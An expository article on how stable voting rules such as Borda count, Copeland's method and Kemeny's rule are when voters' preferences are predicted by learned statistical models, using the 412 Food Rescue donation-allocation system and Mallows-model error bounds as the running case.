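# Stability of voting rules when voters' preference models are estimated with error

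## Learned voter models and the vote among them

Virtual democracy automates decisions that a group would otherwise have to make one at a time. Each person first answers a set of sample questions, and a computer fits a statistical model to that person's answers. When a real decision comes up, the models rank the options and a voting rule merges the rankings into one. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed the scheme for the dilemmas a self-driving car might face. The models always contain some error, so the vote among them can have a different result from a vote among the people themselves. How often that happens depends on how accurate the models are and on the voting rule.

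### The food-donation system

412 Food Rescue is a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call when they have surplus food about to expire. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive the food, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day one dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe the system they built with the non-profit to rank the possible recipients of each donation.

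The voters are people with a stake in the service: donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the organisation's own staff. Lee and colleagues started with 23 participants, counting a couple who answered together as one. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, and the other eight dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed.

In each comparison, a participant chose which of two randomly generated recipients should get the donation. Everyone made 40 to 50 comparisons in a first session, and 13 people later made another 50 to 100. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a paper on the same system by a largely overlapping team, gives a figure of roughly 100 comparisons per voter. Seven features describe each recipient: travel time from the donor, number of clients, the neighbourhood's access to food, its median income, its poverty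 rate, the weeks since the last donation, and the number of donations over the past three months.

The usual measure of how well the resulting models predict people is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of the training data that the model gets right. Kahng and colleagues put this at about 0.9, but it varies between individuals. Lee and colleagues tested the learned models of 14 participants on 50 new comparisons each and found accuracies from 0.56, barely better than chance, to 0.94. Half of the models reached 0.9, and the average was about 0.83.

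Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and five of the 15 who compared it with their learned model preferred it. One of them, who ran a shelter and food pantry, preferred his own rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and pairwise accuracy measures agreement with case-by-case answers, which he didn't trust. Most of the theory about learned voter models assumes that each voter has a true ranking, which the comparisons reveal.

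When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, from a database of 380. Borda count, a rule that awards points by position, combines the rankings, and the dispatcher chooses from the top twelve. Votes are weighted by group. Nearly all the participants wanted the staff to have the most say, and the average of their proposals gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three employees share the staff's 46%, so each has about 15%, while each of the six donors has less than 2%. An error in one employee's model can therefore distort the result much more than the same error in a donor's.

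Lee and colleagues ran the finished system on 1,760 past donations from a five-month period. It spread the food much more evenly than the dispatchers had. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same amount and 100 when one gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. The median trip also fell slightly, from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are good, but they only compare the system with the dispatchers' past choices. They don't show whether the 23 participants would have produced the same list if they had ranked the 380 recipients themselves.

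### How a voter model works

The voter models in the food system are random utility models. Every alternative x has a typical utility μ(x) for a given voter. Each time the voter considers x, she perceives a utility drawn at random from around μ(x), and when she compares two alternatives she picks the one with the higher draw, so the model allows for inconsistent answers to close questions. "Utility" here means how much good the voter thinks a donation would do for society, rather than for herself.

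Lee and colleagues use the Thurstone-Mosteller version, in which the draws follow a normal distribution, and they assume that typical utility is linear in the features:

μ(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇x₇

Here x₁ to x₇ are the recipient's seven features and w₁ to w₇ are the voter's weights, which are all the computer has to learn. Noothigattu and colleagues give each draw variance ½, so the difference between two draws has variance 1, and the voter prefers x to y with probability Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 98% for a utility difference of 2 and 54% for a difference of 0.1. Gradient descent, an optimisation procedure, adjusts the weights to fit these probabilities to her actual answers as closely as possible. The computer can then rank recipients she has never seen by computing μ for each one and sorting.

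A linear model has a single weight on size, so utility can only rise or fall with size, but several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to small or large ones. Lee and colleagues also tried squared terms, higher polynomials, decision trees and a neural network. The squared terms captured the shape of people's preferences better, but overall accuracy fell slightly, most likely because there were more weights to learn from the same few answers. Lee and colleagues therefore kept the linear model, which was also the simplest to explain.

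To see the effect of an error in the weights, suppose a voter weighs two features, nearness to the donor and poverty of the neighbourhood, each scored from 0 to 1. Her true weights are 5 for nearness and 6 for poverty, but the computer estimates them as 5 and 6.5.

| Recipient | Nearness | Poverty | Utility with true weights | Utility with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
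| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.95 |

Her true ranking is A, B, C, but her model's ranking is B, A, C. Recipient A scores 0.5 higher than B on nearness and 0.4 lower on poverty, so A ranks above B when the poverty weight is less than 1.25 times the nearness weight. The true ratio of the poverty weight to the nearness weight is 1.2, and the estimated ratio is 1.3. Recipient C is worse than both A and B on both features, so it ranks last under any positive weights.

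Asking her directly about A and B wouldn't settle it quickly either, since she would name A only 54% of the time. A voter model's errors are typically between alternatives that the voter herself finds hard to tell apart, and it gets most of her clear preferences right. But 380 recipients form 72,010 pairs, and many neighbours in a list that long will have nearly equal utilities. A model with slightly wrong weights will almost certainly reverse some of these pairs.

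### Three voting rules on one profile

A profile is a list of rankings, one per voter. The true profile contains the voters' actual rankings, but the system has only the predicted profile, which contains the rankings that the voters' models produce.

Suppose five voters with equal weight rank the three recipients. The true ranking is A, B, C for three of the voters, including the one above, and B, C, A for the other two.

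Borda count gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it on each ballot. Three voters rank A first, so it gets two points from each, 6 in total. Those three voters rank B second and the other two rank it first, so B gets 7. C gets 2. The Borda ranking is B, A, C.

Most other well-known rules for producing a ranking start from head-to-head contests, in which one alternative beats another if more than half the voters prefer it. The pairwise majority graph has a point for each alternative and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each contest, labeled with the margin in votes. In the example, A beats B by 3 votes to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0, so the margins are 1, 1 and 5.

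Copeland's method scores an alternative by the number of others it beats. A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, so A wins and B, the narrow winner under Borda count, comes second.

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters. A ranking's score is the number of voters who order a pair of alternatives the other way, summed over all pairs. The ranking A, B, C has two dissenters on A against B, two on A against C and none on B against C, so it scores 4. The Borda ranking B, A, C scores 5, and the other four rankings score 6, 9, 10 and 11. Kemeny's rule therefore picks A, B, C, as Copeland's method does.

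*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) defines a family of pairwise-majority consistent (PMC) rules, which return the majority ordering whenever there is one, that is, whenever every pairwise contest has a strict winner and the majority preferences contain no cycle. Copeland's method and Kemeny's rule both belong to this family, so they agree whenever a majority ordering exists. Copeland's method ranks alternatives by the number of contests they win, and in a majority ordering the top alternative beats all the others, the next beats all but one, and so on down. Kemeny's rule picks the ordering that has the fewest disagreements with the votes, and the majority ordering has the fewest on every pair at once. Kahng and colleagues also list the Slater rule, ranked pairs and Schulze's method as members.

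The members of the family differ only when majorities tie or form a cycle. A cycle occurs, for example, when one voter ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, because A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. In all other cases, every member shares any weakness of the majority ordering.

Borda count isn't a member, because its scores depend on how far apart two alternatives are on each ballot. In the five-voter example, the two voters who rank A last, behind both B and C, lower its score relative to B by more than the other three voters raise it by ranking A just above B. The majority ordering depends only on which alternative in each pair more voters prefer, so a voter who ranks A one place above B counts as much as one who ranks it 200 places below.

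In this example, five models vote and four of them are perfect. The fifth, which has the poverty weight of 6.5, ranks B, A, C where its voter would rank A, B, C. The order of A and B on that ballot is the only error in the vote.

| Rule | True profile | Predicted profile |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B (7 points), A (6), C (2) | B (8 points), A (5), C (2) |
| Copeland | A (2 wins), B (1), C (0) | B (2 wins), A (1), C (0) |
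| Kemeny | A, B, C (4 disagreements) | B, A, C (4 disagreements) |

One voter's model mispredicted a close preference between A and B, which reversed the majority between them. Copeland's method and Kemeny's rule therefore give the donation to B on the predicted profile, but would give it to A on the voters' true preferences. This is a flip, where a rule ranks two alternatives in opposite orders on the true and predicted profiles. Borda count produces the same ranking on both profiles, and B's lead grows from one point to three.

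Little follows from this, because the error happened to favour the alternative that Borda count already had ahead, and it is just as easy to build a case that goes the other way. In one such case there is a fourth recipient, D, four voters rank A, B, C, D, and a fifth ranks B, C, D, A. Borda count puts A ahead of B by 12 points to 11, and A also beats B by four votes to one. If the model of one of the first four voters swaps A and B, Borda count puts B ahead by 12 points to 11, but A still beats B by three votes to two.

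Under any rule that responds to the ballots, model errors will flip the result between two alternatives that are close enough by that rule's own measure. A fair comparison of rules must measure how likely flips are when the alternatives are not close, with errors in all the models at once and in both directions.

### The question, and an older one that resembles it

Kahng and colleagues ask which voting rules are likely to give the same output on noisy estimates of people's preferences as on their true preferences. In their analysis, each voter's predicted ranking is her true ranking with random errors that follow a Mallows model, in which a ranking is less probable the more pairs it orders wrongly. They prove that Borda count is likely to preserve the order of alternatives whose scores are far enough apart, but that pairwise-majority consistent (PMC) rules can fail even when the majorities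 are large.

A rule needs more than stability, meaning a low probability of flips when the voter models contain error. A rule that always returned the recipients in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable but useless. Comparing stability makes sense only among rules that someone might reasonably choose for other reasons.

Noothigattu and colleagues use "stable" in a different sense, to mean that if some alternatives are removed and the original winner remains, it still wins. They also had less reason to worry about the choice of rule. They have 1.3 million voters and a car that must decide in an instant, so they merge all the voter models into a single summary model in advance. They prove that a very broad class of rules, including Borda count and Copeland's method, will select the alternative with the highest typical utility in that summary. Kahng and colleagues point out that merging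 can lose a good deal of accuracy. The food system has 23 voters and takes about five seconds per donation, so it has time to consult every model separately, but the rules can then disagree.

Voting theory has a much older problem that also involves noisy rankings and is easily confused with this one. It dates to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Elkind and Shah's *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* (2014) describes how Condorcet treated votes as noisy estimates of an objective ranking of the alternatives by their true quality, which voting was meant to uncover. The natural method is then maximum likelihood, which chooses the ranking that would make the observed votes most probable. According to the history in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021), Peyton Young showed almost two centuries later that this method gives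 Kemeny's rule for any number of alternatives. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2005), asked which common rules are maximum likelihood estimators under at least one noise model, and found that only some are.

In Condorcet's problem, if two people rank the recipients differently, at least one of them has made a mistake, and with enough voters the mistakes average out. In virtual democracy, two voters can disagree without either being mistaken. A volunteer who cares about driving time and a food pantry director who cares about poverty each have a true ranking, and perfect models would preserve the difference between them. The noise is the difference between each person's true ranking and the one her model predicts. Condorcet's true ranking also stays the same whichever rule is used to look for it, whereas in virtual democracy the correct outcome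 is whatever the chosen rule would return on the voters' true rankings, so Borda count and Kemeny's rule can have different correct outcomes.

How well a rule solves Condorcet's problem of recovering a single true ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well it works when each voter has her own. Caragiannis and colleagues studied how many votes a rule needs to recover a single true ranking from Mallows noise. For every PMC rule, this number grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives, and no rule can achieve a slower rate of growth. Yet Kahng and colleagues find the same rules inadequate when every voter has a true ranking of her own.

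## Stating the requirement and measuring the models' error

No voting rule is stable in every respect. A rule might preserve the winner but reorder the middle of the ranking, or handle random errors well and systematic ones badly. Anyone choosing a rule therefore has to decide which part of the outcome must be the same on the true and predicted profiles, and under what kind of error. They then have to measure how much error the voter models contain, which is harder than it looks because the same accuracy figure can correspond to very little noise or a great deal.

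### Which outcome has to survive

The food system shows a dispatcher twelve recipients out of 380, so a flip between the recipients in places 200 and 201 affects no one. A flip matters when it brings one recipient onto the shortlist and pushes another off, which can happen in 12 × 368 = 4,416 pairs. If the system automatically gave each donation to the top recipient, only the 379 pairs that include the winner would matter. Preserving the whole ranking requires that none of the 72,010 pairs flip.

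The whole ranking is the hardest to preserve because it always contains near-ties. Under Borda count, a recipient's score averaged over voters lies between 0 and 379, so the 379 gaps between neighbours in the final ranking average at most one point, and less when voters disagree about the top and bottom. Small errors are enough to flip some of these pairs. If each neighbouring pair had only a 1% chance of flipping, independently of the others, the whole ranking would be preserved about 2% of the time. For a shortlist, only the gap between twelfth and thirteenth place has to be wide.

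Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove something similar for a single ranking learned from noisy comparisons. They score each item by its probability of beating a randomly chosen item. Counting wins finds the top k items reliably if the kth and the next one differ in score by more than a certain threshold, and no method is reliable when the difference is below a fixed fraction of that threshold. To get the whole ranking right, every pair of neighbours has to clear the threshold. The number of comparisons that suffices grows with the inverse square of the smallest difference, so halving that difference quadruples the number. (They call their method Copeland's, but it adds up individual comparisons won, which makes it closer to Borda count than to the Copeland's method described earlier.)

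*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) shows that the shortlist is certain to be right if the difference in score at the cut is more than twice the largest error in any estimated probability. In that paper, too, an item's score is an average of estimated probabilities, so the error in the score can't exceed the largest error in any of them.

The choice of outcome can also change which rules look good. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) compares only the robustness of the winner under five rules, using simulated elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters. When voters' rankings scatter around one common order, Copeland's method and Borda count are the most robust, and plurality, which counts only first choices, is the least. There is therefore less reason to avoid Copeland's method when only the winner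 matters and voters broadly agree.

Kahng and colleagues ask about a rule's whole output, but their result for Borda count covers one pair of alternatives at a time. The chance that at least one of several pairs flips is at most the sum of their separate chances, so a guarantee for single pairs can be extended to a winner or a shortlist, as long as the pairs that matter are far enough apart.

### What kind of error

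The most demanding requirement is that a voting rule remain stable under any errors up to some limit. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* takes this approach, looking for rules whose outcome barely changes even if a large group of voters colludes.

Requiring a minimum pairwise accuracy for voter models does not protect against the worst case. Suppose every voter ranks the same recipient last out of 380, and every model ranks that recipient first but gets all the other pairs right. Each model then has 379 of 72,010 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 99.5%, but any sensible rule will put the worst recipient at the top because every ballot does. No reasonable rule can be stable in the worst case if we know only that the models are 90% accurate, so the requirement has to assume something about how errors arise.

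The usual assumption is that errors are random and independent across voters, so when one model overrates a recipient and another underrates it, much of the error cancels out in the vote. In *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022) start from any profile, even one chosen to cause trouble, and perturb each voter's ranking separately. They argue that realistic noise should rarely reverse a ranking completely, because small shocks don't usually reverse a person's opinions. They study whether rules satisfy certain axioms, but the problem has the same structure in virtual democracy. The designer doesn't know the voters' true rankings for the next donation, so the guarantee should hold for every true profile, with high probability over the errors.

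The food system's models don't quite fit this either, because each has a fixed error in its weights. The model of the voter in the earlier example puts slightly too much weight on poverty for every donation, so in close cases it picks the poorer recipient where she would pick the nearer one. If the errors were redrawn for each donation, the organisations that lost out on one would tend to gain on another, but with fixed weights the same ones keep losing out until someone retrains the model.

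Errors within one ranking are also correlated, since a poverty weight that is too high raises every recipient in a poor neighbourhood. Errors may still be independent across voters, because the computer fits each model to a different person's answers, unless something biases many of the models in the same direction.

### The Mallows model

Kahng and colleagues assume random, independent errors and describe them with the Mallows model. It starts from the Kendall tau distance between two rankings, which is the number of pairs they order differently. The rankings A, B, C and B, A, C are at distance 1, and A, B, C and C, B, A are at distance 3. If σ* is the true ranking and d(σ, σ*) is its distance from some other ranking σ, the probability of drawing σ is

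Pr(σ) = φ^d(σ, σ*) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional wrong pair multiplies the probability by φ, which is between 0 and 1. With three alternatives, a true ranking of A, B, C and φ = ½, the probabilities are as follows.

| Ranking | Wrong pairs | φ^d | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1/2 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1/2 | 0.190 |
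| B, C, A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/8 | 0.048 |

Another way to draw from the same distribution is to order each pair separately, correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ) and wrongly with probability φ/(1 + φ). If the results form a cycle instead of a ranking, the procedure starts again from the first pair.

With φ = ½, each pair is ordered correctly with probability 2/3. All three pairs are correct with probability 8/27, and they form a cycle with probability 6/27. After cycles are discarded, the ranking A, B, C makes up 8/21 of the remaining draws, which is the 0.381 in the table.

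The restarts make the model more accurate on pairs that are far apart in the ranking. Before any restart, A and B are ordered correctly two times in three, and so are A and C. But when C comes out ahead of A, the comparisons with B often create a cycle. Among the draws without a cycle, A is ahead of C in 16 out of 21, or 76%, and ahead of B in 67%. This seems right for voter models, which should rarely confuse a voter's favourite with her least favourite. Shah and Wainwright criticise earlier work for assuming the same accuracy at every distance, which would make the best item as likely to lose to the worst as to the runner-up.

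Kahng and colleagues concede that the Mallows model is widely thought to describe human voters' mistakes poorly, but they argue that it suits machine predictions much better. Their reasons are that the computer learns from comparisons, the designer tests it on comparisons, and the Mallows model depends only on the number of wrongly ordered pairs. But the Mallows model corresponds to predicting each pair separately and starting again whenever a cycle appears. A linear voter model computes a utility for every recipient and sorts them, so cycles can't occur, and its errors come from a few weights. The Mallows model is best treated as a convenient approximation whose fit needs checking.

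The voters have different true rankings, so each predicted ranking is drawn around its own voter's true ranking. Most uses of the model draw all the rankings around a common centre. In the five-voter example, three of the predicted rankings are drawn around A, B, C and two around B, C, A. The noise parameter φ is the same for every predicted ranking, which is a considerable simplification when accuracy ranges from 0.56 to 0.94.

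### From measured accuracy to φ

A designer cannot observe φ directly but can measure pairwise accuracy, β, which Kahng and colleagues put at about 0.9. Setting β = 1/(1 + φ), the accuracy for two neighbours in the voter's ranking, would understate the noise. It gives φ = 0.11, at which the model's chance of misordering two recipients 30 places apart would be less than one in 10²⁷. That is implausibly low for a model trained on about 100 comparisons.

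They therefore introduce a second parameter, the rank distance κ. They treat β as the accuracy on comparisons between the voter's top alternative and the one in position κ of her true ranking, so κ = 2 means immediate neighbours. Their Lemma 3 gives the relation between the three quantities:

β = κ/(1 − φ^κ) − (κ − 1)/(1 − φ^(κ−1))

For κ = 3 and φ = ½ this is 3/0.875 − 2/0.75 = 0.76, the same as the 16 out of 21 above. The proof builds the predicted ranking by inserting the alternatives one at a time, in the voter's true order, at random positions. Once the κth alternative is in, later insertions can't change its order relative to the top one, so the total number of alternatives doesn't matter. The formula also holds for any two alternatives κ − 1 places apart in the true order.

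There may be no neat way to turn this around and express φ in terms of β and κ, but Lemma 4 gives an upper limit:

φ ≤ ((1 − β)/β)^(1/(2κ−1))

To prove it, Kahng and colleagues rewrite Lemma 3 as a polynomial equation that φ must satisfy, and then drop two terms whose sum can't be negative. The limit is enough for their theorem on Borda count. If the rule withstands more noise than the models contain, it withstands the actual amount as well. Someone with real data can do better by solving Lemma 3 numerically, trying values of φ until the right β comes out. For β = 0.9, the results are:

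| Rank distance κ | φ from Lemma 3 | Upper limit from Lemma 4 | Accuracy on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 58% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 51% |

All five rows describe a model with 90% accuracy, but we can't judge a model from that figure without knowing how far apart the tested alternatives were. A model that scores 90% on neighbouring alternatives is close to perfect, while one that scores 90% on alternatives 99 places apart does little better than a coin toss on neighbours.

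Kahng and colleagues reason that some value of κ will match the observed accuracy, so a theorem covering every κ will apply to the real system. They don't claim that anyone really compares the top alternative with the κth. Their reasoning is enough for a theorem, but a designer still needs a specific value of κ.

For tests on random pairs, it is possible to do without κ. The average accuracy over all pairs depends only on φ and the number of alternatives, m. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, quote an exact formula for the expected number of wrong pairs:

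mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i), summed over i from 1 to m

The expected share of mistakes is the expected number of mistakes divided by the total number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2. With 380 recipients and an expected share of 10%, φ is about 0.954 and κ is about 69. The φ of 0.71 from the row for κ = 10 would imply 98.7% accuracy on random pairs, far higher than any measured accuracy.

A φ of 0.954 is a lot of noise. The model would rank the voter's true favourite first less than 5% of the time, in its top twelve only 43% of the time, and about 22nd on average. With the average accuracy of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found in their tests, φ is about 0.975 and the favourite would come about 41st on average. These figures are for one voter's model, before any errors average out across voters.

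The same value of φ implies different error rates for lists of different lengths. Boehmer and colleagues show that if φ stays fixed, the share of wrongly ordered pairs shrinks towards zero as the number of alternatives grows. An accuracy of 90% on random pairs corresponds to a φ of about 0.40 with 12 alternatives but 0.954 with 380. Estimating φ on a short test list and then using it to simulate the full database therefore makes the models look much more accurate than they are.

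The conversion also assumes that mistakes are as common at the top of the list as in the middle, which need not hold for errors in the weights. Suppose a voter's true utilities for the 380 recipients and her model's estimates are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve. If the model orders 90% of random pairs correctly, its estimates correlate with the true utilities at 0.95, and it ranks her favourite second or third on average, not 22nd. This is because the few recipients at the top of the list have utilities well apart from the others, and most of the mistakes happen in the crowded middle. If many recipients are almost equally good, however, the top will be crowded too, so even accuracy on random pairs doesn't determine how safe a shortlist is.

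### What to record when validating a model

Since accuracy depends heavily on distance, a validation should report accuracy separately for close, medium and distant pairs. The voter's true ranking is unknown, so the distances have to come from her model's ranking of a real list of recipients, which is imperfect but usable. Reporting accuracy by distance also tests the Mallows model. If φ is 0.954, accuracy should be about 58% for recipients 10 places apart, 83% at 50 places and 97% at 100. If accuracy rose much faster or slower with distance, the errors would not fit the Mallows model, and conclusions drawn from a single φ would be unreliable.

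Accuracy should also be recorded for each voter and each group, because the votes have different weights. In Lee and colleagues' tests of the learned models, accuracy averaged 0.92 for two of the three staff members, 0.85 for the five people from recipient organisations, 0.82 for the two donors and 0.77 for the five volunteers. Weighting by each group's share of the vote gives an average of 0.86, slightly above the unweighted 0.83, because the staff have the largest share. But the third staff member, with about 15% of the vote, didn't complete the questions needed for the test. The eight people who dropped out early still have models in the vote, but their accuracy was measured only by cross-validation, where it averaged 0.819.

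The record needs to specify which model it refers to. All five volunteers tested had also written their own scoring rules, and for three of them the rule predicted their answers better than the learned model did. For the volunteer whose learned model scored only 0.56, the handwritten rule scored 0.80. Participants who thought the type of food mattered had two learned models, one for common donations such as bread and one for less common ones such as meat. Each of these models had only about half the training data and needs its own test.

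Fifty comparisons give only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. A model that gets 45 of them right has a measured accuracy of 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. Splitting the 50 by distance leaves too few in each band to learn much about one voter, so the curve of accuracy against distance will usually have to combine answers from a whole group of voters.

Asking voters some of the same questions twice also shows how much of the apparent error comes from their own inconsistency and how much from the model. If a voter is nearly indifferent between two recipients and would pick the better one only 54% of the time, even a perfect model of her preferences would match her answer only 54% of the time.

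The test pairs should resemble the decisions the system will make. Lee and colleagues generated recipients at random from realistic ranges of the features, so many pairs would have had an obvious winner. Who makes a real shortlist depends on how the system ranks the recipients around twelfth place, which are all fairly near, fairly poor or overdue for a donation and differ only slightly. A better test would take past donations, have the models rank the recipients that were open and could handle that type of food, and ask the voters to compare recipients just above and just below the cutoff.

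## Why Borda count keeps clear orderings

Borda count can produce a reliable ranking from inaccurate voter models because it averages each recipient's position across ballots. With 380 recipients, a recipient's average score is 380 minus its average position. Many models have to misplace two recipients in the same direction before one wrongly overtakes the other. Kahng and colleagues use this fact to put an upper bound on the probability of such an error.

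### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 concerns two alternatives, x and y, where x has the higher score on the true profile. Let B*(x) be x's total Borda score on the true profile, B(x) its total on the predicted profile, and n the number of voters. For any accuracy β above ½ and any ε above 0, there is a constant T such that if

B*(x)/n ≥ B*(y)/n + 2s, with s ≥ T κ log κ,

then

Pr[B(x)/n > B(y)/n] ≥ 1 − εⁿ.

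If x's score exceeds y's by a large enough gap, the chance that the predicted profile puts them in the wrong order is at most εⁿ. The gap of 2s means that voters rank x an average of 2s places above y. Some voters may rank y far above x, as long as others rank x far enough above y to maintain that average.

The error probability εⁿ shrinks exponentially as voters are added. With ε = ½ and 23 voters, it is about one in 8 million. This is small enough that if all 4,416 pairs that could change the dispatcher's shortlist had the required gap, the chance of any of them flipping would be at most about 0.05%.

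The required gap depends on the noise through β, the accuracy, and κ, the rank distance at which that accuracy applies. A larger κ means noisier models and requires a larger gap. The gap grows as κ log κ, so doubling κ slightly more than doubles it. Kahng and colleagues were surprised that the growth is so close to linear. The required gap doesn't depend on the number of alternatives, and the result places no condition on the true profile apart from the gap between x and y, so it holds however much the voters disagree.

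The theorem gives no value for the constant T, which depends on β and ε. For β = 0.9 and ε = ½, the main inequality in the proof gives a T of about 7.3, using natural logarithms. At κ = 10 the theorem then requires a gap of about 340 points, while the largest possible gap among 380 recipients is 379. The theorem describes how the required gap grows, but the lemmas behind it are the place to look for an actual number.

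### The proof

The first step limits how far a single alternative can move in a single predicted ranking. If φ is the Mallows noise parameter, the probability that an alternative ends up at least s places above its true position is at most

φ^s / (1 − φ),

and the same limit applies to falling s places. With φ = ½, a move of ten places or more in a given direction has a probability of at most 0.2%.

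This result comes from Braverman and Mossel's *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009). Their proof, like that of Lemma 3, inserts the alternatives one at a time. The kth alternative belongs at the bottom of the list so far, and the probability that it is inserted i places higher is at most φ^i. Later insertions can only push it down, so it can finish s places too high only if it was inserted at least s places too high. The probability of that is at most φ^s + φ^(s+1) + …, which equals φ^s/(1 − φ). Inserting the alternatives in reverse order, from the bottom of the ranking up, gives the same bound for finishing s places too low.

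Lemma 5 extends this from one ranking to the average over n voters. Suppose there are 100 voters and x's average score falls by 7 points. The models that rank x too low must then have lowered it by at least 700 places in total. Perhaps all 100 lowered it by 7 places, or 50 of them lowered it by 14. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities for separate voters multiply, and any particular way of reaching 700 has a probability of at most φ^700/(1 − φ)^100. There are many ways to divide 700 places among 100 voters, so the proof counts them and adds up their probabilities. The result is

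Pr[x's average score falls by s or more] ≤ (2e(n + ns − 1)/(n − 1) · φ^s/(1 − φ))ⁿ,

where e is 2.718. The number of ways to divide up the places grows with s, but φ^s shrinks faster. Once s is large enough, the expression in brackets is below 1, and raising it to the nth power makes it tiny.

Braverman and Mossel had proved a similar result for the average position of an alternative when all the noisy rankings come from one true ranking, which they wanted to recover. Kahng and colleagues noticed that the argument doesn't depend on a shared ranking, because it uses only the distance between an alternative's position on each predicted ballot and its position on the same voter's true ballot. Even if a volunteer ranks a food pantry 3rd and a donor ranks it 300th, the errors in their models still average out.

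Lemma 6 compares two alternatives, x and y. If x starts with a lead of 2s, y can catch up only if x's average falls by at least s or y's rises by at least s. The probability that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so the bound on the probability of a flip is twice the bound in Lemma 5. Kahng and colleagues then obtain Theorem 1 by replacing φ with the upper bound from Lemma 4.

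The multiplication in Lemma 5 requires errors to be independent across voters. If many models share an error, a total fall of 700 places can be quite likely.

The proof also assumes the same φ for every voter. It still holds for models of differing quality if φ describes the worst one, since a better model is less likely to move an alternative any given distance. But one very poor model then determines the required gap for everyone. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the least accurate model scored 0.56, and a φ that fits this model is so close to 1 that the guarantee is useless.

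Finally, the theorem gives every voter equal weight. The food system weights its 23 participants unequally, so if their random errors were equal in size, the average would be no more precise than that of about 12 equally weighted voters.

### How large a gap is enough

With 100 voters and φ = ½, Lemma 6's upper bound on the probability of a flip is above 1, and so uninformative, for a gap of 12 points. The bound falls to about 0.014% at 13 points and to less than one in 10¹⁶ at 14 points. An alternative that voters rank 14 places above another on average is therefore practically certain to stay ahead.

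The food system's models are much noisier than this, with a φ of about 0.954 if they get 90% of random pairs right. At that level, Lemma 6 requires a gap of more than 430 points, however many voters there are. No two recipients can be that far apart, so the lemma gives no guarantee for this system.

Most of this is slack in the proof, and a small change removes much of it. An alternative can't rise by more places than the number of alternatives it wrongly overtakes. In the insertion process, this number is at most a geometric random variable that takes the value i with probability (1 − φ)φ^i and has mean φ/(1 − φ). A standard Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent variables is far above its mean, can then replace the counting in Lemma 5. For 100 equally weighted voters, the table shows the gap at which each method limits the probability of a flip to 1%.

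| φ | Gap required by Lemma 6 | Gap required by the Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 points | 3 points |
| 0.7 | 33 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 161 | 25 |
| 0.954 | 434 | 57 |

With 23 equally weighted voters and φ = 0.954, the Chernoff bound requires a gap of about 77 points, which makes it a modest but usable guarantee for a list of 380 recipients. Neighbours in the final ranking are at most one point apart on average, so the bound protects the recipient in twelfth place against recipients far down the list, but not against those in thirteenth or twentieth place. A vote among these models can therefore be trusted to keep an unsuitable recipient off the shortlist, but not to pick exactly the right twelve.

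### Simulations

Kahng and colleagues also measured how often Borda count flips pairs in simulated elections with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. They drew each voter's true ranking from a Mallows model around one of two opposite rankings, choosing the first with probability p and the second otherwise. They then repeatedly drew a predicted ranking around each true one and counted flips, grouping pairs by their score gap on the true profile in bands one point wide. They tried p = 1, 0.7 and 0.5, and nine values of φ from 0.1 to 0.9.

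With p = 1, there were no flips for φ up to 0.3. At higher noise, flips were most common when the gap was smallest and quickly became rare as it grew. The highest error rate in any band was about 0.7% at φ = 0.4, about 10% at φ = 0.5 and about 50% at φ = 0.9. The same pattern appeared for the other values of p.

The values 0.7 and 0.8 are probably the most relevant to learned voter models. In a list of 40, they correspond to accuracies of about 90% and 83% on random pairs, close to the figures for the food system. At these values, the highest error rate with p = 1 was between about 35% and 45%. Borda count, like any rule, is therefore close to a coin toss for near-ties at these accuracies, and it has an advantage only when the gap is larger.

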